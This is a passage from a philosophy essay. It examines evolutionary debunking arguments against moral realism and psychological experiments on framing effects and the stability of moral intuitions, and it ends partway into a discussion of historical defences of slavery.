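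The biology is also uncertain. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and presents her argument as conditional on them. According to *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, debunking arguments have traditionally rested on a story about how our moral faculties might have arisen. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that Street and another debunker, Richard Joyce, rely on. These doubts are of limited help to realists, because if moral beliefs come mainly from culture instead, realists still have to explain why the customs that spread would be the true ones.

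### Joyce's argument

Street asks why people value some things rather than others. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce asks why people think in terms of moral obligation at all, and concludes that their moral beliefs are unjustified.

*The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a Harvard lecture handout, sets out his reasoning. Our ancestors first evolved a disposition to help their relatives. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton discovered, selection favours such help when

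r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half. If we measure costs and benefits in children, selection favours giving up one child to help a sibling only if the sibling has more than two extra children as a result. Our ancestors then evolved a disposition to help non-relatives who would return the help, together with hostility towards people who took help and gave none back.

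People needed a motive to keep up this behaviour. A desire to help is unreliable, because people get tired or distracted, or want something else more. Joyce thinks that a belief that one must help, whatever one wants, motivates people more reliably. Selection would therefore have given people a disposition to believe in moral obligations, and that belief would have been just as useful if no such obligations existed.

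Usefulness alone does not undermine a belief. Arithmetic was presumably useful too, but if an ancestor saw three lions enter a cave and two come out, the belief that one was still inside was useful because it was true. Joyce therefore needs the further premise that moral beliefs would have helped our ancestors even if false. To show why this premise matters, he describes John, a paranoid man who would believe that a certain woman was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this about John, his belief gives us no reason to think she is. Like the insensitive judge's verdicts, it carries no information, and Joyce thinks the same is true of everyone's moral beliefs.

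The woman may still be out to get John. To show that moral beliefs are probably false as well as unjustified, Joyce needs an independent reason to think that moral obligations are unlikely to exist. According to the handout, his reason comes from Gilbert Harman, who argued that we do not need moral facts to explain anything we observe. The handout's objection is that Harman's argument, if it works, establishes nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, without any help from evolution. This seems correct. Evolution then supports only the weaker conclusion that moral beliefs are unjustified, which is all the argument from corrupted judgment needs.

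### From evolution to God

Street gives up realism, and Joyce gives up the justification of moral beliefs. A 2023 article in the *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion* keeps both and rejects naturalism instead. Its author considers whether the universe had a creator who was willing and able to give people true moral intuitions, and argues as follows:

1. If there was no such creator, the truth of our moral intuitions made no difference to how useful they were.
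2. If their truth made no difference to their usefulness, it made no difference to which intuitions evolution and society selected.
3. If it made no difference to that, our intuitions very probably do not match the moral truth closely.
4. People can have largely accurate and complete moral beliefs only if their intuitions match the moral truth closely.
5. So if there was no such creator, people very probably do not have largely accurate and complete moral beliefs.

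If there was such a creator, however, people probably do have extensive moral knowledge. Anyone who thinks they have it therefore has a reason, other things being equal, to believe in such a creator. On this view, theism is the best account of who that creator would be. The argument does not imply that atheists lack moral knowledge or that God decides what is right.

Much depends on the third premise, which is defended with a story about Myrtle, an inventor who loves green Jell-O. She builds a machine that gives her husband Bert whatever moral beliefs will make him prepare some. Usually he believes that husbands have a duty to serve it at a certain hour. On days when he is angry with her, he believes that serving it would be a just punishment. Nearly all these beliefs are false. Myrtle then modifies the machine so that each flip of a switch picks a goal at random, such as collecting purple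 notebooks or selling nuclear secrets to terrorists, and convinces Bert that he has an overriding duty to pursue it. His new beliefs will hardly ever match the moral truth. On this argument, survival and reproduction are just one more possible goal, no more likely than a random one to coincide with what is good. Most people would say that survival is far more likely to do so than collecting purple notebooks, but they would be relying on a moral intuition.

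The doctrine of the Fall weakens this argument in two ways. First, it lowers the probability that people would have moral knowledge if a creator existed. Suppose, using invented figures, that this probability would be 0.9 without the Fall, and that the probability of moral knowledge without a creator is 0.1. Moral knowledge then multiplies the odds in favour of a creator by 9. If the Fall reduces the 0.9 to 0.3, it multiplies them by only 3. If the Fall reduces it to 0.1, moral knowledge leaves the odds unchanged and the argument fails. Second, the doctrine makes it less certain that people have moral knowledge, which is the evidence the argument starts from.

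Aquinas could accept these reductions and keep most of the argument, since he thought sin left much moral knowledge intact. Barth could keep hardly any of the argument, and would not have wanted to. Kuyper might say that it is enough for some people to have moral knowledge, and that believers have it because God renews them. But believers disagree about morality so much that this is hard to establish. The Fall does help theists explain why a faculty that God designed would make people despise outsiders. But every error they explain in this way is also a gap in human moral knowledge, so the more errors they blame on the Fall, the weaker their evidence becomes.

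### Replies that assume a moral truth

Realists who do not believe in a creator often reply that the moral beliefs favored by natural selection can match moral truths even if neither selection nor moral truth influences the other. A falling barometer accompanies bad weather without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. In separate 2010 papers, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg each proposed a third factor of this kind to link moral beliefs with moral truths.

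Enoch's third factor is that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. Selection favours whatever promotes survival, and an efficient way to make people promote it is to make them believe that doing so is good. If survival is good, that belief is true, so people will tend to have true beliefs about value even though selection did not favour those beliefs for being true. Wielenberg argues instead that a creature has rights because it has certain mental capacities, and that it needs these capacities, or closely related ones, to believe that it has rights. The capacities therefore explain both the rights and the belief.

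Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to answer Street's dilemma without assuming that his moral premise about the badness of pain is true. If the premise is true, he argues, realists can accept one side of the dilemma, and if it is false, they can accept the other. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had. This may protect realism as a theory, but a person who wants to know whether to trust her intuitions still has to find out whether the premise is true.

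Street objects that assuming moral truths in reply to her argument begs the question. Vavova illustrates the worry in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* with a patient whose optometrist suspects a problem with his colour vision. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his vision must be fine. Darwin's bee-like people make the objection more pressing, because they could argue that the flourishing of the hive is good, that selection made them value it, and that their moral beliefs, including the one about brothers, are therefore mostly true. This argument has the same form as Enoch's, so its form cannot show whether they or we are right.

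According to the theistic argument, these replies would also rescue too few of our beliefs, even if their premises were true. Selection may never have led us to notice values unconnected with survival, and Wielenberg's reply covers neither special duties to friends nor cruelty to animals that have no concept of rights. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to vindicate all of common morality. A second objection from the same source is that Enoch's premise leads to an extreme utilitarianism, on which a young hostage should torture a dozen very old people to save his own life, because he is more likely to have children. This objection is weak, since Enoch says only that survival is somewhat good, and other things may be good or bad as well.

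Vavova thinks that debunkers cannot forbid moral assumptions without losing their own argument. She points out that a process can favour beliefs for some reason other than their truth and still be reliable. Selection favours useful beliefs about cliffs and tigers, but these are mostly true. A debunker therefore has to assume that true moral beliefs differ from useful ones. Nearly everyone accepts this, since few people think they have a duty to produce as many babies as possible. But it is a claim about what morality is like. If we may rely on such claims, we may also rely on the claim that pain is bad. We can then use it to find and correct the errors that selection has caused. If we may not rely on any such claims, we have no idea where the moral truth lies, and so no reason to think that selection led us away from it.

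Myrtle's machine supports Vavova's point. We are confident that the machine misleads Bert because we already know that husbands have no general duty to make Jell-O. Someone who knew nothing about morality could not tell whether the machine was making Bert's beliefs better or worse.

The best rejoinder is that a belief can lose its support without anyone showing that it is probably false. Street gives the example of a person hypnotised into believing that Hayes was the twentieth US president. Once she discovers this, she should give up the belief, even if she has no idea who the twentieth president was. Vavova replies in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that if we must give up every belief for which we lack an independent reason, we must also give up our belief in tables and chairs, because nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them. The argument then no longer depends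 on evolution and leads to scepticism about everything.

The theistic argument is meant to differ from scepticism of this general kind. Being unable to rule out a deceiving demon is different from believing that one exists. According to the argument, naturalists are in the second position, because they believe that selection ignored moral truth. But a deceiving demon, by definition, makes people believe falsehoods. To know that selection has had a similar effect, we would need to know roughly which moral beliefs are true, which takes us back to Vavova's dilemma. She acknowledges that her dilemma does not show that our moral beliefs are accurate. It does make it reasonable to keep using some of them to look for errors in the rest.

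### Reflection and its starting points

People may also have reasoned their way beyond the values selection gave them. Over the centuries, many have given up blood feuds and come to care about foreigners and animals, and some choose to have no children. Street considers the suggestion that reflection corrects our values, much as a compass and a little steering correct a boat's course. She answers that the judgments people would rely on when reflecting are contaminated too.

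A simple calculation shows that this answer works only if people's moral judgments are right more often than not. Suppose a person settles a yes-or-no moral question by following the majority of three independent judgments. If each judgment is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time. If each is right half the time, so is the majority. Reflection of this kind therefore magnifies whatever accuracy or inaccuracy people begin with.

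Reflection also uses facts, as Street allows. A man who thinks that foreigners deserve less because they suffer less may change his mind when he learns that they suffer just as much. He still needs the judgment that suffering matters, but one sound judgment can correct many others. Realists can also draw some encouragement from mathematics. The ability to count small numbers of things probably helped our ancestors, and people have since used it to prove theorems that would have given those ancestors no advantage. But mathematicians began with true beliefs about small numbers, and Street disputes whether people began with any true moral beliefs.

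### Discounting only some intuitions

If people may use some moral judgments to correct other judgments, evolution might have a more limited use in ethics, helping them identify the intuitions they should discount. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, and Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, argue that people should discount intuitions against harming one person as a means of helping others, but keep the impartial thought that more deaths are worse than fewer.

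The main example develops Foot's runaway tram. Most people would steer the tram away from five people and toward one, but most think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge into its path, although this too would kill one and save five. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer explains the difference by noting that for most of human history people could kill one another only at close quarters. They therefore evolved a strong emotional reaction to pushing and hitting, but not to throwing switches, which did not exist. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one seems to him more like a rational insight, similar to Sidgwick's principle that each person's good matters equally.

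According to Greene's dual-process theory, deontological judgments, which people naturally justify by appeal to rights and duties, tend to come from quick emotional reactions, while utilitarian judgments about moral dilemmas tend to come from slower, deliberate reasoning. Greene thinks we should not expect quick reactions to handle unfamiliar problems well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of this worry, that emotional intuitions which served our ancestors may be out of date in modern industrial society.

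If the theory is right, people should give more deontological answers when they are hurried or distracted than when they have time to think. The psychologist Bostyn describes an early experiment by Greene and colleagues, with 82 participants, in which a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. Some later experiments failed to reproduce this. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task affected moral judgments.

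In *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), Alina Fahrenwaldt and three colleagues combined 731 effects from 139 studies. They found that people were more likely to make deontological judgments when relying on intuition, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If 50 in every 100 people gave the deontological answer after careful thought, about 54 would give it when relying on intuition, with the confidence interval running from about 52 to 56.

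The interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect, so the result gives Greene's theory some support. It does not support the claim that deontological judgments are mainly unreflective reactions, because in this example careful thought reduces their number only from 54 to 50. The true effect of intuition could be larger, since hurried participants may still reflect a little, but it could also be smaller. A narrower meta-analysis pooled 68 studies, with about 14,000 participants, that used four standard ways of encouraging or hindering careful thought. The average effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and there were signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Careful thought can also have the opposite effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for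 their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms and no more sensitive to consequences.

Even a large effect would not settle which answers are right. An experienced nurse, for example, may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill when a novice with a checklist does not. A willingness to sacrifice one stranger to save five also does not reliably indicate impartial concern. In 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept such sacrifices are not generally more impartial in other ways, such as giving up something of their own to help distant strangers.

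Greene and Singer also need impartial intuitions to escape the criticism they apply to other intuitions. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that they do, because selection would not favour equal concern for everyone. A parent who did as much for strangers' children as for her own would probably leave fewer descendants. This argument is good but limited. If a mother has the intuition that she ought to rescue two unknown children from a fire instead of her own child, kinship cannot explain it, and under Huemer's proposal for screening intuitions, that would count in its favour.

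But selection can produce an intuition that it did not directly favour. People who evolved to care about relatives and allies may have come to care about everyone by learning to generalise. A reputation for impartiality may also have attracted allies. Either explanation would account for this concern whether or not everyone's good really matters equally.

Kahane raises a more serious difficulty in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The principle that everyone's good counts equally can't guide action until we know what is good. To settle that, utilitarians rely on beliefs such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that did not mind injury would soon have died. If such an explanation is enough to discredit a belief, Singer loses this one too; otherwise, he needs some other reason to discredit partiality. Street is at least consistent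 on this point, because she also argues against a realist understanding of the badness of pain.

Selim Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), argues that the other reason is itself a moral intuition. On his view, the reaction to the footbridge is discredited by the judgment that killing a man with one's hands is morally no different from killing him from a distance. Anybody who accepts this could have discounted the reaction without knowing any biology. Berker is right about what the argument depends on, but psychology and biology can still help by revealing what a reaction responds to. Few people would say that they object to the push because it takes muscular effort. If they learn that this is why they object, they can ask whether it matters.

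Singer's explanation also covers fewer intuitions than he needs it to. McCloskey's sheriff does not have to touch the man he frames, so a reaction to violence at close quarters cannot explain why the frame-up seems wrong. Another evolutionary explanation might be that people who feared treacherous neighbours were more likely to survive. But that would equally explain why betraying a friend for money seems wrong, and utilitarians usually agree that it is wrong. To discount the intuition about the sheriff and keep the one about the friend, they would have to show that the first has a fault the second lacks, such as changing when the same case is worded differently.

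## Experiments on the stability of moral judgment

Psychologists have given different people different descriptions of the same case to test whether wording changes moral judgments. They have also varied the order of cases and asked people about the same cases a week apart. Unlike evolutionary explanations, these experiments do not depend on guesses about the distant past. Researchers can also use them to find mistakes without first deciding which moral claims are true. If a woman says on Monday that a surgeon may kill a patient for his organs and on Tuesday that he may not, and nothing about the case has changed, one of her verdicts is false.

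### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who compared relying on intuitions to drawing a thermometer from a box of partly faulty ones, used such experiments to attack moral intuitionism. His argument concerns framing effects, which occur when people judge a case differently because of its wording or its place in a series, although its morally relevant facts stay the same. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

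1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing effects influence a moral intuition, it is unreliable.
3. Framing effects often influence our moral intuitions.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

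The intuitions could still be true if this conclusion is correct. A person could also still be justified in believing that the sheriff should not frame an innocent man, if she could infer this from something else she had reason to believe. But intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs need no such support.

Sinnott-Armstrong treats an intuition as a kind of belief, and the experiments record only people's answers. The experiments can therefore miss intuitions that people have but reject, though people's answers probably match how the cases seem to them most of the time.

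Demaree-Cotton proposes that intuitions are unreliable if frames are sufficiently likely to determine them. This is weaker than the claim that any framing effect makes an intuition unreliable, which is too strong because even a reliable sense like eyesight is sometimes wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit, but he thinks a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to put its probability of error as high as 0.45. Whether his argument succeeds therefore depends on how large framing effects are.

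### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described in terms of lives saved, but by only 22 per cent when it was described in terms of deaths.

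*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), by McDonald, Graves and colleagues including Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). This means that, on average, the two groups' mean answers differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

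Journals appear to have published the larger effects and left out smaller ones. Small studies tended to report larger effects than large studies, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the average effect fell to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

A common approximation converts d into an odds ratio:

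ln(odds ratio) = d × π / √3

The corrected d of 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, so if 50 of 100 people approve of an option under one description, about 60 will approve of it under the other. The uncorrected d of 0.50 gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, which raises the number from 50 to about 71. The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth, although any such correction depends on guesses about unpublished results. Even the uncorrected difference of about 21 points is much smaller than the 50-point gap in the original experiment.

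These averages come mostly from one kind of problem. Of the roughly 240 effects that McDonald and colleagues analysed, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. A person can prefer a guaranteed rescue to a gamble without thinking the gamble wrong, so some of these answers may not be moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton leaves the original disease experiment out of her review for this reason.

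Defenders of intuition also question whether the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves some hope for the others, whereas "400 people will die" leaves none. If so, the two groups were judging different cases, and neither has to be mistaken. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show this for each experiment separately. That is fair, but so many of the experiments used the disease problem that an objection that succeeded against it would apply to most of the evidence.

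### How many judgments depend on the frame

Demaree-Cotton reads the evidence more favourably. In one experiment she cites, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants read about a man selling a car who lies to the buyer about a likely defect. They rated how immoral the lie was if the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When participants read about the stranger first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, but only 66 per cent did when they read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the judgments of 22 per cent of people, and that the other 78 per cent would have given the same answer either way.

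She repeats this calculation for other published experiments on order and wording. In those that found an effect, about 80 per cent of judgments, on average, would have stayed the same. She thinks this is enough to give intuitions some initial justification, though she admits she has no strong intuition about where the limit is.

McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton's review left out many published studies. They also argue that the difference between two groups can understate the proportion of people whose judgments depend on the frame. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of an act under one description and 40 per cent under another. Perhaps 20 in every 100 people would switch from approval to disapproval, and nobody would switch the other way. But the totals would be the same if 40 switched from approval to disapproval and 20 switched the other way. The difference between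 the groups is therefore only the minimum proportion of people affected, so Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is the maximum proportion unaffected.

People may be wrong even if their judgments don't depend on how a case is described. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people would change their verdict between two equivalent descriptions, and that half of all participants read each one. Each of these 20 is right under one description and wrong under the other, so they will give about 10 wrong verdicts. The other 80 may all be right or all be wrong, so the total error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. An effect of this size therefore shows neither that the error rate reaches the 45 per cent that Sinnott-Armstrong considers unacceptable nor that it is acceptable.

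An effect of this size would not weaken otherwise good evidence much. Suppose irrelevant wording settles a fifth of the verdicts of the sound judge in the earlier table, as if by a coin toss. Her likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 2.4. When an act seems wrong to her, the probability that it is wrong rises from 0.5 to 0.71 instead of 0.75.

The damage could be greater if several frames affect the same judgment. If three frames each independently determined a fifth of judgments, nearly half of judgments would be determined by at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility but notes that nobody had studied how frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still considered this unclear seven years later.

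A comparison of separate groups also cannot show whether framing always sways a fifth of people or sways everyone a fifth of the time. To find out, researchers have to give the same person both versions. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is more cautious than Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier claim that framing effects give people reason to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general.

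Demaree-Cotton also rejects the idea that if people need evidence about framing to defend an intuition, the intuition must get its justification from that evidence. Learning that framing effects are small removes a reason to distrust the intuition, but no one could infer from it that turning a tram is wrong. Similarly, if the factory visitor learns that the red lamps are switched off, he can trust his eyes again, but his reason for thinking the widgets are red is still that they look red.

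### Judging the same case a week later

Judgments can change even when the wording and order stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save several people. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated each act from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it". They rated the acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

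The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Participants changed 49 per cent of their ratings. About half of these changes stayed on the same side of the question, and some moved to or from the neutral midpoint. But 14 per cent of all ratings reversed, from saying the act should be done to saying it should not, or vice versa. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so they were not mostly small movements around the midpoint.

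Changing one's mind for a good reason does not make one's judgment less reliable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence that participants had changed their ratings for good reasons by inviting them back for a third round, in which 241 gave usable answers. If reasons had persuaded people, we would expect their new ratings to last, but the odds of a change in the third round were about three times as high for those who had already changed a rating. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 17 per cent of the changes between the first two rounds. The researchers acknowledge that such self-reports are weak evidence, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

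Some of the instability may also come from the survey. A participant who cares little about an imaginary shark attack may answer carelessly, but would think harder if real swimmers were in danger. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error could explain part of their results. But philosophers also test theories against imaginary cases, and their reactions may be similarly unstable.

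As with framing, the reversals set a minimum for error. When someone gives two incompatible verdicts on one act, at least one is wrong, so a reversal rate of 14 per cent means that at least 7 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. It does not set a useful maximum. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a person has the same probability of being right each time and that her two answers are independent. If she is right 92.4 per cent of the time, she will reverse her verdict in

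2 × 0.924 × 0.076 = 0.14

or 14 per cent of cases. But if she is right only 7.6 per cent of the time, the calculation is the same and she will reverse it just as often. The retest cannot distinguish an excellent judge from a terrible one. A master who approves of flogging his servants every day for forty years has perfectly stable judgment.

### Do philosophers judge more steadily?

Philosophers might avoid these problems, since they know the standard cases and are practised at spotting irrelevant differences. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the runaway tram problem in random order. They then judged two scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms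 of saving people and the other in terms of people dying.

Half the participants were told to reflect, think of arguments on both sides and consider other ways of describing each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Order and wording influenced the philosophers as much as they influenced the other academics, and the instructions and delay did not reduce the effects. Being familiar with the problems, having a stable opinion beforehand and claiming expertise on the specific issues also made no difference.

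An earlier study by the same two researchers suggests that the order of cases can also influence which principles philosophers accept. One was a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, 62 per cent of philosophers who read the side-effect cases first accepted it, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the means cases first. Academics in other fields showed no significant difference.

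Schwitzgebel and Cushman predicted that the order in which people consider moral cases could affect which principles they accept. People who read about pushing a man off a footbridge before they read about diverting a tram are more likely to judge the two acts alike, and they may then reject a principle that treats the acts differently. If so, a philosopher who adjusts her principles to fit her judgments about cases could reach a different theory because of which case she considered first. The evidence is tentative, though, because order did not affect philosophers' acceptance of a principle about killing and letting die.

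A 15-second delay is also a poor substitute for the years a philosopher may spend on a problem while colleagues criticize her arguments. She could answer a survey carelessly and still take care in her published work. Careful work may correct the effects of order and wording, but the experiment gives philosophers no reason to assume that their training has already done so.

### Smells and dirty desks

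Some researchers have claimed that a person's surroundings, such as a dirty desk or a disgusting smell, can also change her moral judgments. Such effects would be especially worrying because people can't always avoid these surroundings. But the evidence for them has not held up well. McDonald and colleagues report that a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found the effects to be weaker than many moral psychologists had claimed.

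Knobe (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that a series of failed replications has shown that subtle priming cues do not radically shift people's moral judgments, while the research on framing still looks solid. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) likewise describes order effects on moral decisions as well established. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which a clean smell influenced philosophers about as much as other people, but in the opposite direction. This finding deserves little weight, because an effect that changes direction between groups could easily be due to chance, especially when similar effects have proved hard to reproduce.

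Knobe thinks that researchers misunderstood framing because they associated it with these cues. On his view, a framing effect may come from intuitions that are individually stable but inconsistent with each other. In the disease problem, the certain option seems right to him under one description and the gamble seems right under the other, but it also seems impossible that the description could make a difference. He has all three intuitions at once, much as an optical illusion persists after a person learns it is an illusion.

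If Knobe is right, at least one of the three intuitions is still false, so Sinnott-Armstrong can still say that framing exposes error. But the person has a better chance of correcting it, because she can compare the descriptions and decide which intuition to give up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants did no better when told to consider other descriptions, which is discouraging. However, they may not have followed the instruction, and seeing both wordings together takes less imagination.

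Knobe's explanation fits the retest results less well. Participants read the same wording both times, with only the names changed, so the reversals cannot have come from two intuitions that respond to different wordings. The reversals look more like noise, which a person can reduce by judging a case on several days and going with her most common answer.

### Which differences are irrelevant

A change in verdict reveals an error only if the feature that varied is morally irrelevant. Often its irrelevance is hard to dispute. Demaree-Cotton gives the example of hearing a scenario in a Scottish accent, which obviously has no bearing on whether it is wrong to turn the tram. In other cases, it is less clear whether the feature matters morally.

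In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams imagined a traveller called Jim who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Experimenters told some participants the story about Jim and told others the same story about "you". Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent said that Jim was obliged to shoot, but 19 per cent said that they themselves would be. The difference was reversed among philosophers, with 9 per cent saying that Jim was obliged to shoot and 36 per cent saying that they would be.

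Sinnott-Armstrong treats this as a framing effect because he thinks the identity of the person is morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, since a reader knows far more about her own motives, feelings and abilities than about Jim's, and some of these may affect what she ought to do. But it would be odd if they affected philosophers and other people in opposite ways, so at least one group has probably made a mistake. Deciding which requires a view about what people in Jim's position owe the captives.

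McDonald and colleagues accept that psychology can show that a moral judgment is unreliable only where both sides agree that the factor influencing it is irrelevant. The argument from framing relies on the judgment that wording and order don't matter, so it can't discredit all moral judgments at once. Vavova makes a similar point about evolutionary debunking, but Sinnott-Armstrong is in a stronger position than the evolutionary debunkers because his argument requires very little moral knowledge. Two logically equivalent descriptions describe the same act, and one act cannot be both permissible and wrong. Evolutionary debunkers need a good deal of moral knowledge to show that selection led people astray.

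### Hard cases and firm judgments

Most of these experiments use dilemmas in which every option is terrible. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to affect people less when they judge clearer and more familiar wrongs. She cites research outside ethics, where framing has less effect on people with strong attitudes or a personal stake. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child.

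The experiments provide some evidence that some moral judgments are more stable than others. In one study, 32 per cent of participants said that a man should not turn the tram when they read the most acceptable case first, and 68 per cent said so when they read the least acceptable one first. For pushing someone off the footbridge, the figures were 76 and 80 per cent. The study had only 25 people in each group, but other experiments have also found that order affects judgments about turning the tram more than judgments about pushing. In the retest study, participants reversed 20 per cent of their verdicts on diverting the gas and 8 per cent of their verdicts on killing the patient for his organs.

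Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that ratings of their dilemmas were about as stable overall as answers to other moral questionnaires, including ones about general moral statements. This suggests that judgments about dilemmas may not be unusually unstable, though the questionnaires used different scales and intervals between tests.

People's verdicts on the surgeon were more stable than their verdicts on the gas leak. This helps critics of utilitarianism, who rely heavily on the intuition that it is wrong to kill a patient for his organs. The sheriff was not among the six dilemmas, but his case resembles the surgeon's more than the gas leak, because he too would kill an innocent person in order to use that death to help others. Verdicts on his case may therefore be fairly stable as well. That would need testing, but these experiments give utilitarians little reason to single out the intuition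 about the sheriff as unstable.

Another defence of intuitionism distinguishes considerations from verdicts. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century intuitionist, held that some moral claims are self-evident, meaning that a person who properly understands them is justified in believing them without further evidence. He thought this was true of claims about what counts for or against an act, such as that breaking a promise counts against it, but not of verdicts about what someone should do all things considered. On his view, people can disagree about the tram, or keep changing their minds about it, and still have reliable intuitions about which features of the case matter.

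In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) repeated two experiments by James Andow. Andow had asked people whether the death of a bystander counted against pushing him in front of a train, and whether saving five people counted in favour of it. Framing had little influence on the answers overall, but in some experiments nearly a third of people rejected claims that intuitionists consider self-evident. Dabbagh suspected that they had misread "counts against" as "should not be done". He therefore asked some participants first what should be done, and then told them to judge each consideration without regard to the act's other effects.

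In the first experiment, 70 per cent of answers agreed with the claims with Andow's wording and 90 per cent with the clearer wording. In the second, which had 399 participants and also varied the order of the cases, the figures were 66 and 87 per cent. With Andow's wording, 91 per cent agreed that saving five people counted in favour of diverting the train when they read that case first, but only 62 per cent when they read it after the case of pushing. With the clearer wording, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent, and order made no significant difference to agreement with any of the claims. About as many people agreed with the claims as correctly answered a simple puzzle about which of three men was the smallest, so inattention may explain much of the remaining disagreement.

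Dabbagh admits a weakness in his wording. He told participants that a death was "a negative aspect" of the act and that it counted against doing it, and some may have agreed with the whole statement because they accepted the first part. The wording also comes close to giving people the answer. Since each group had only about 100 people, the experiment could easily have missed an order effect of five percentage points. He says his results do not show that moral intuitions are reliable, only that these experiments do not indicate that they are unreliable.

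Intuitions about relevance may well be more stable than verdicts, but they are less useful for choosing between theories. A utilitarian and her critic can agree that saving hundreds of lives counts in favour of the frame-up and that killing an innocent man counts against it. They disagree about which matters more. Dabbagh's participants judged each consideration on its own, and such judgments cannot settle that disagreement.

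## Errors shared by a whole society

Most of Dabbagh's participants agreed about which features of a case count for or against an act. Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same view separately. But people learn much of their morality from one another, and whole societies have agreed on moral claims that almost everyone now rejects.

### The defence of slavery

Almost every ethical theory that philosophers now defend condemns slavery, so we can treat its acceptance as an error without first deciding which theory is correct.

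Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and he described the art of justly acquiring slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Exodus orders punishment for a master whose slave dies directly from a beating, but lets him off if the slave recovers within a couple of days, on the ground that he owns the slave. In the American South before the Civil War, ministers and professors wrote books defending slavery.

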